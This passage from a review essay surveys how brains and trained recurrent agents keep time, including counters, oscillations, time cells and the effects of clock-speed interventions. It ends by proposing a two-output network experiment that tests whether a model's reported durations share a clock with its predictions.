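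These limits apply to the measures, not directly to the underlying traits. If each measure had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true correlation of 0.48 after correcting for measurement error. The data allow only a much weaker link in the predicted direction, because the interval for real delays ends at −0.03.

But even a correlation close to zero would not show that people ignore their clocks when they decide whether to wait. Suppose the value of a delayed reward is

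value = amount / (1 + k × c × delay),

where c is the speed of a person's clock and k is how much that person dislikes waiting. Choices depend on the product of k and c, so speeding up anyone's clock by 20% would make that person less patient. Now suppose that clock speeds typically differ between people by 5%, while k differs by a factor of 2.7 and is unrelated to c. On a logarithmic scale, clock speed and impatience will have a correlation of only 0.05, and measures with a reliability of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.025. The clock drives every choice in this example, but people differ so much in how they feel about waiting that a study of 226 people would be very unlikely to detect it.

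The study is therefore good evidence that clock speed doesn't explain why some people are more patient than others. George and colleagues also conclude that time perception and decisions about waiting rely on separate processes, but the study is much weaker evidence for that. They suggest that the tasks make different demands, because producing an interval means following time as it passes, while choosing a delayed reward means imagining a future interval.

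The correlation between patience in the survey and patience in the game was −0.05, so people's choices about imaginary delays barely predicted their choices when they had to sit through the delays. This resembles the gaps between language models' stated and revealed preferences. It also has some of the same ambiguity, because the survey and the game differed in their rewards and in how people learned about the delays.

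To find out whether the internal clock affects waiting, researchers would need to change its speed within the same individual. They could extend Soares's method by using light to activate the same dopamine neurons while mice judge the length of gaps on some trials and choose between a small early reward and a larger late one on others. Because dopamine also signals reward, the experiment would need further trials in which the rewards differ in size but not in delay. If the light changed those choices too, a shift in patience could come from a change in how the mice value rewards rather than from the clock.

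## Timing in networks trained end to end, and what carries over from brains

The experiments on animals leave open whether judged durations and timed actions depend on the same clock, partly because researchers can record and alter only some of the cells involved, whereas in an artificial network they can do this for every unit. End-to-end training adjusts all of a network's weights together to reduce the error in its final outputs, so nobody decides in advance how the network should keep time. If it still develops the methods that brains use, studying it could help to answer whether the two share a clock, and results from brains could guide research on language models.

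### Keeping time with and without memory

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to reward, to train agents to reproduce time intervals. The agents looked at a simulated screen and moved their gaze across it in small steps. Two flashes marked an interval of 10 to 100 frames (0.17 to 1.67 seconds). The agent then had to wait equally long before moving its gaze to a target, and earned a reward if the wait was close enough.

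One agent was recurrent, with a layer of 128 units whose activity carries over from one frame to the next. It became almost perfectly accurate, even on intervals that were not in its training. The main pattern in its activity was a counter that rose steadily from the first flash to the second, then fell back to its starting level by the end of the wait. For an interval of 40 frames, such a counter would rise for 40 frames and fall for another 40. The average traces look much like recordings from the parietal cortex of monkeys doing a similar task.

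The other agent was feedforward, so each action depended only on the image in front of it. It learned more slowly and less accurately, but its waits still followed the intervals. It kept time by moving its gaze, which set off along the same path after the first flash in every trial. If the gaze moves one step per frame and the second flash comes after 40 frames, the gaze is then 40 steps along the path, and the view from there is enough to identify the interval. The agent then turns onto another path, which takes a further 40 frames to reach the target. Different intervals need different positions on this second path, because the agent can only use the current view to determine how long it still has to wait.

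Deverett and colleagues compare this strategy to that of rats that learn to time an interval by running through a fixed routine of movements. In the feedforward agent, the quantity that drives behaviour is the position of the gaze on the screen. A probe could find elapsed time in the hidden units, but only because they respond to what the agent sees. An experimenter who moved the gaze would change the agent's timing without changing the network. A language model has a similar resource, since each token it produces becomes part of its input and the text gets longer as it works.

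The feedforward agent also made errors like those of people and monkeys. Its waits varied more for longer intervals, and it overestimated the shortest intervals and underestimated the longest. This is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because any system that works from a noisy measurement, whether it uses a clock in the cortex or a path across a screen, can reduce its errors by pulling its answers toward the average. The intervals in this task had a mean of 0.92 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.48. If the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, the best linear estimate keeps 85% of each deviation from the mean, so an interval of 1.67 seconds comes out at about 1.56 on average.

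### Oscillations and trajectories

Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, trained a recurrent agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. Its units oscillated with a period of four frames, most strongly in those with the most influence on the decision to mark. After training, the agent earned the maximum reward of 5 on a blank video and 4.35 on random frames, so its timing depended little on the images. But agents trained only on blank, constant or random video failed to learn the task in the same amount of training.

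Pednekar and colleagues compare the agent to a model of the striatum in which cells detect when many oscillating cortical cells peak together. They note that those cortical cells keep their own frequencies, while the agent's units adopt the frequency of the task. The oscillation is weak evidence of how the agent keeps time, because any network that acts every four frames must contain something that repeats every four frames, and a counter that resets at four would also do so. Disabling or altering the oscillating units might have distinguished an oscillator from a counter, but the team did not do this.

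In *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models*, Bi and Zhou (2019) separated the stages of a timing task. Their recurrent networks measured a gap of 0.6 to 1.2 seconds between two pulses, held it in memory for a variable delay, and then left the same gap between a go signal and their response.

While the network measured the gap between two pulses, its state moved along almost the same path at the same pace in every trial, so its position when the second pulse came gave the length of the gap. During the delay, the network stored this length as a position along a line. While it produced the interval, its state followed similar paths at different speeds, moving about half as fast for 1.2 seconds as for 0.6. About 40% of the variation in activity lay in a part of the state whose activity stretched in time almost perfectly with the interval. Activity in monkeys' medial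 frontal cortex stretches similarly.

Bi and Zhou predict that before an animal has learned a delay, its activity will run at a fixed pace, and that stretching will appear only with training. Activity in the passive mice in the ramping study is consistent with the first half, since it followed the same course whatever the interval.

### Time cells and what they do

Neuroscientists have found *time cells* in the hippocampus and many other brain areas. These cells become active at a particular moment after an event. Lin, Huang and Richards looked for them in recurrent agents trained on two tasks (*Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, 2023). In one, the agent judged which of two stimuli had lasted longer. In the other, it saw a stimulus on the left or right, waited through a delay, and then had to choose the opposite side. This second task requires memory but no timing.

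Both tasks produced time cells and ramping cells, but the timing task produced more ramping cells. As in animals, the time cells that peaked later stayed active for longer. Units did not stretch their activity to fit stimuli of different lengths, whereas units in Bi and Zhou's networks did stretch theirs when the networks produced an interval.

The memory task may have produced ramps because these agents also learn to predict reward. At each step they estimate the *value* of their situation, which is the expected reward reduced by 1% for every step of waiting. A reward of 1 that is 40 steps away has a value of 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.67, rising to 0.90 when 10 steps remain, so an accurate value estimate ramps up toward the reward. When Lin and colleagues gave the agent separate recurrent layers for value and for choosing actions, ramping cells appeared in the value layer and almost none appeared in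 the action layer, where activity oscillated. Ramps in these agents therefore seem to depend on prediction, the explanation that the ramping study rejected for its mice.

Lin and colleagues tested what time cells and ramping cells contribute by disabling some of them. Performance fell equally whether they disabled time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units. They conclude that the cells matter mainly because they contribute to the network's overall dynamics. But time cells and ramping cells made up a large share of the units, so a random set would have contained many of them.

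They also compared trials where the agent judged the durations correctly with trials where it was wrong, and a decoder read elapsed time equally well from both. Huang, Lin and Richards (2022), in *Time cell encoding is decoupled from time perception*, had reported the same result in a larger network, where decoding was 99.56% accurate. They conclude that the agents' encoding of time is separate from their judgement of duration.

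This dissociation is weaker than it sounds, because the units start every trial at zero and receive the same input at each step of the first stimulus. Unless something adds noise, their activity at step 12 is identical in every trial where the stimulus lasts that long, whatever the agent decides later. The agent also samples its answer from the probabilities it computes, so some errors occur after the timing is over. Others could arise in remembering the first duration or in comparing the two. The finding shows that the errors don't come from a clock running at the wrong speed, but the judgement could still depend entirely on the encoded time. In Gouvêa and colleagues' rats, by contrast, decoded time did run faster on trials that the rats judged long.

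Some networks have time cells by design. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* builds on evidence that the time constants of hippocampal time cells are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If a row of cells has time constants of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, playing the same events at half speed shifts the pattern of activity by one cell without changing its shape. A network with this spacing can recognise a sequence at a speed it was not trained on. Because the spacing was built in, this success is evidence that it is useful, but not that end-to-end training would produce it.

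### When the timed action is the report

In most of these tasks the agent can express a duration only by acting at the right moment. The timed action is also the report, so these agents can't show a gap between a stated duration and the one that drives behaviour.

Reproduction tasks also may not reveal a change in clock speed that lasts the whole trial. Suppose an intervention slows an agent's clock to 80% of its normal speed throughout. The agent measures an interval of 100 frames as 80, then waits until its clock reads 80, which takes 100 frames. The errors cancel, so the behaviour looks normal. Slowing the clock only while the agent measures gives a wait of 80 frames, and slowing it only during the wait gives 125.

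The agents of Lin and colleagues come closest to having two outputs, since they produce both a value estimate and a choice. In the version with separate layers, the two outputs had different internal dynamics. But the value estimate isn't a report of duration, and the agent uses it only while learning. Changing the estimate after training therefore can't affect any choice, so a dissociation produced that way would follow from the design.

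*When and How-Long* describes a model that uses a steady ramp to measure how long an event lasted and a logarithmic scale to track how long ago an event happened. The model was tuned with an evolutionary procedure instead of being trained end to end, and both quantities are about past events. None of these studies trained a network to predict an event and report a duration through separate outputs, and then intervened on the internal state that both outputs depend on.

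### Time in untrained networks

Some findings from brains apply to artificial networks more directly than others. The ramping study's claim that a circuit can encode elapsed time without learning to do so illustrates a wider theory. *Timing as an intrinsic property of neural networks* (Goel and Buonomano, 2014) reviews models in which circuits keep time over fractions of a second through the ordinary properties of their cells and connections, with no dedicated clock.

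Artificial networks allow a stricter test than new mice, whose brains have already developed and learned a great deal. In Lin and colleagues' untrained networks, almost every unit met the criteria for a time cell. Deverett and colleagues trained an agent whose recurrent layer kept its random initial weights, and it learned the task as well as the ordinary recurrent agent. The rest of the agent's network could still learn, so it probably learned to read time from the random layer's activity. The agent could also have used its gaze to track time, but the feedforward agent, which could use only its gaze, was less accurate.

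Noise limits how long an untrained network can encode time. If a unit keeps 90% of its activity at each step, activity that starts at 1 falls to 0.35 after 10 steps and to 0.005 after 50. It changes by 0.035 between steps 10 and 11, but by only 0.0005 between steps 50 and 51. Noise of 0.01 would hide the second change but not the first. Training can slow the decay or replace it with something steadier, such as a counter.

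The untrained networks had no ramping cells, which seems to conflict with the ramps in inexperienced mice. Part of the difference may come from how Lin and colleagues defined a ramping cell, which required a correlation of at least 0.9 between a unit's average activity and time. A unit that recovers from suppression along the curve 1 − e^(−t/τ) has a correlation of 0.97 if the delay lasts two time constants, but only 0.86 if it lasts five, because it then spends most of the delay near its final level. A random network whose units settle quickly would therefore have no ramping cells by this test, even if its units recover the way the mouse neurons do.

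In a transformer, it is even less surprising that time can be decoded, because the network has access to the position of every token. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports a related result for diffusion language models, which produce a passage by refining all of it over many steps. Probes on the activations at a single token predicted how far the process had gone, with an R² above 0.5 in every layer of two models. But the passage becomes more complete during this process, so the probes may detect how much text is still missing. The paper also reports steering the models with a signal related to this time, which is better evidence that they use the information.

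The claim about untrained circuits therefore carries over, at least to recurrent networks. So decoding time from a trained network is evidence that training made the network keep time only if decoding works less well on a random network of the same design.

### What could count as clock speed

Cooling the striatum or changing dopamine shifts judgements as if a clock had changed speed. A recurrent network has a close counterpart, which is how far its state moves at each step. Researchers could replace the normal update with

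new state = old state + s × (normal next state − old state).

The network runs as usual when s = 1. When s = 0.8, it moves 80% as far at each step, and if its path is smooth, it follows nearly the same one more slowly. The method suits the gradual counter in Deverett and colleagues' agent better than Pednekar and colleagues' oscillations, which change greatly from one frame to the next.

Some networks have a part that can set the speed. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* describes a network in which a second signal, modelled on chemicals such as dopamine, scales the effect of the recurrent connections. The network measures an interval and reproduces it as a ramp of the same length. In a simplified linear version, with convenient units, the output grows at the rate

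change in output per unit of time = (s − 1) × output,

where s is now the modulating signal. At s = 1 the output stays still. At s = 1.1 it doubles in about 6.9 units of time, and at s = 1.2 in about 3.5. Raising this one number while the network judges a duration would be a reasonable imitation of the experiments on dopamine.

An ordinary transformer has no state that keeps changing between tokens. Its nearest equivalent of elapsed time is a count of tokens, and its nearest equivalent of speed is the rate at which it converts tokens into seconds. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studies two timers that language models update in the same hidden states. It examines what information remains after removing the plane that carries a timer, and how moving the state from one timer value toward another changes the output. This move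 is like setting a clock forward. To imitate a change of speed, researchers would have to shift the count by an amount that grows with every token.

A shift might also not last. In a recurrent network, a change to the state affects every later step, as in Yang and colleagues' mice, whose timing signal paused and then resumed. A transformer can instead recompute its count from the earlier text at each position. Changing the count at one token then affects the count at the next only if the network uses the changed value.

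*ChronoState* (2026) avoids these problems by supplying elapsed time from outside the model. A trusted part of the system measures the time and feeds it into the language model's activations as a number, without any text. Multiplying that number by 0.8 would be exactly equivalent to slowing a clock, and researchers could measure every output that changed. But they would be testing a channel built to supply the time, so the result would not show that an ordinary language model has a clock whose speed could vary.

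### When training produces one clock or two

Different brain areas may keep partly independent time, and a recurrent network can do the same. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 400 small networks to reproduce intervals of 20 to 50 steps. Each network had to keep time twice, once between two pulses and again before it responded. Some networks used the same path through their state space for both periods, while others used separate paths. Both kinds had the same training and performed well.

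Suppose the path that does both jobs ends in a response. The first pulse starts the network along the path. If the second pulse comes 30 steps later, it moves the state back to a point 30 steps before the response. Such a network responds even if the second pulse never comes, because the path leads to a response anyway. This weakness doesn't show up on the training examples. Turner and colleagues found it by testing the networks on intervals outside the training range.

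Four types of solution accounted for 93% of the networks. The type depended partly on the network's design. The most common type among networks with a design called GRU never occurred among the 400 simpler networks, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a network uses one clock or two. *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs* varies the task instead. Its networks had to produce the same short and long responses in two versions of the task. In one, a continuous signal set the interval, and in the other, each interval had its own brief cue. Because the required outputs are identical, any difference in how the networks keep time must come from the cues or from chance.

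Training a network on several tasks can encourage sharing. When Bi and Zhou trained networks on both a timing task and a similar task without timing, time accounted for more of the activity during the task without timing than it did in networks trained on that task alone. Lin and colleagues' results also suggest that sharing helps, because many of their agents with separate layers for value and action failed to learn.

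Accuracy is another reason for outputs to share clocks. Suppose a network has two clocks with independent errors of 10%. If the prediction uses one clock and the report uses the other, each output has an error of 10%. If both use the average of the clocks, each has an error of 7.1%. Training for accuracy should therefore favour outputs that share both clocks. Separate clocks can still develop, and are more likely if the outputs need different time scales, if few connections link the parts that compute them, or if training stops at a solution that is good enough.

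Training puts little direct pressure on a language model's stated durations to match its internal measures of time. People who write that a task took an hour rarely add how many tokens a model would need for the same work, so a model can learn to predict such sentences without using any count of its own tokens, even if it has one.

### The case for transfer and the case against

Brains and artificial networks may arrive at similar solutions because they face the same problem. To act at the right time, a system has to compare the time that has passed with the time it remembers, and Bi and Zhou suggest this as a reason why activity stretches in both monkeys and networks. The reasoning behind interventions also doesn't depend on what a system is made of, so a double dissociation means the same thing in cells and in artificial units.

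The resemblances are less persuasive. Researchers usually take a network's largest patterns of activity and compare them with familiar recordings. Agents trained to time intervals have developed counters, oscillations, sequences of time cells and paths of eye movements, and each of these resembles something in the literature on animals. Unless researchers predict which one will appear, a match is weak evidence about the brain or the next network.

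These networks also learn differently from animals. The agents in Lin and colleagues' duration task needed about 150,000 trials, during which an algorithm calculated how each weight had contributed to the error. Animals learn in fewer trials, by different rules, and with a lifetime of experience of other timing tasks. The agents' internal state was also reset before every trial, which is not possible with an animal.

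Language models are even less like brains, because their time passes in tokens and their reports of duration can come from human writing alone. A rat that learned to report a gap by choosing a port had to connect its choice to the gap to get water. Nothing similar guarantees that a language model's reports are connected to the durations they describe.

The methods of the animal experiments therefore transfer much better than their results. The finding that the striatum sets the speed of a mouse's timing is no reason to expect a transformer to have a component with that function, but it does suggest what to measure if someone thinks they have found one.

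### An experiment with two outputs

Researchers could test for decoupling directly by training one recurrent network with two outputs. Each trial would start with a coloured cue, blue if an event will follow after 50 steps and red if it will follow after 80. The prediction output would give the probability that the event comes at the next step. On some trials, a request would appear at a random moment instead of the event, and the duration output would state how many steps had passed since the cue.

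Researchers would then vary how strongly training rewards agreement:

total loss = prediction error + report error + λ × (time implied by the prediction − reported time)².

The network's units need noise, because otherwise both outputs could become perfect and the last term would be zero. With noise, two separate clocks whose errors each have variance σ² have a mean squared difference of 2σ², which adds 2λσ² to the loss. Outputs that use the same clock avoid this penalty. If agreement matters, shared clocks should become more common as λ rises.

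A further condition would imitate learning from text by training the network to report the typical duration for the cue's colour, regardless of how many steps had actually passed. This should produce a network that predicts with a clock but reports a learned guess.

After training, researchers would apply two interventions to the shared state. One slows the whole network to 80% of its normal speed from the start of the trial. The other moves a single clock forward by 10 steps at step 30, by swapping in the relevant part of the state from step 40 of another trial. From each altered state, they would run two continuations, one with a report requested at step 50 and one with the event due at step 50. The table gives the reported duration and the step for which the network predicts the event.

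| Internal arrangement | Whole network slowed to 80% | One clock moved forward by 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One clock for both outputs | Reports 40, expects event at 62.5 | Reports 60, expects event at 40 |
| A clock for each output (the report's clock moved) | Reports 40, expects event at 62.5 | Reports 60, expects event at 50 |
| Two clocks, with both outputs reading the average | Reports 40, expects event at 62.5 | Reports 55, expects event at 45 |
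| A clock for prediction, with a guessed report | Report unchanged, expects event at 62.5 | Report unchanged, expects event at 40 |

Slowing the whole network can distinguish a guess from an estimate based on a clock, but it can't show whether the network has one clock or two. Changing a single clock distinguishes all four arrangements. In a network with a separate clock for each output, also changing the clock used for the prediction would complete the double dissociation.

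The two readouts need interventions too. Multiplying the stated duration by 0.8 just before the output checks whether the report can change in this range while the prediction stays the same. This intervention changes only the report in every arrangement, so it gives no evidence about the clocks. A similar change to the prediction's readout checks whether the prediction can change while the report stays the same.

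The hardest step is isolating one clock in a network that may have two, because both normally advance together. Noise can make the report run ahead of the prediction on some trials and fall behind on others. Researchers could compare these two sets of trials and look for the part of the network's state that differs. They could first test the method on networks built with either one clock or two, where they know the answer.

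Turner and colleagues' results show why one trained network would not be enough. Researchers would need to train hundreds of networks at each value of λ and count how many use a shared clock. Repeating the experiment with small transformers, using tokens in place of steps, would show which results depend on a state that carries timing information forward.
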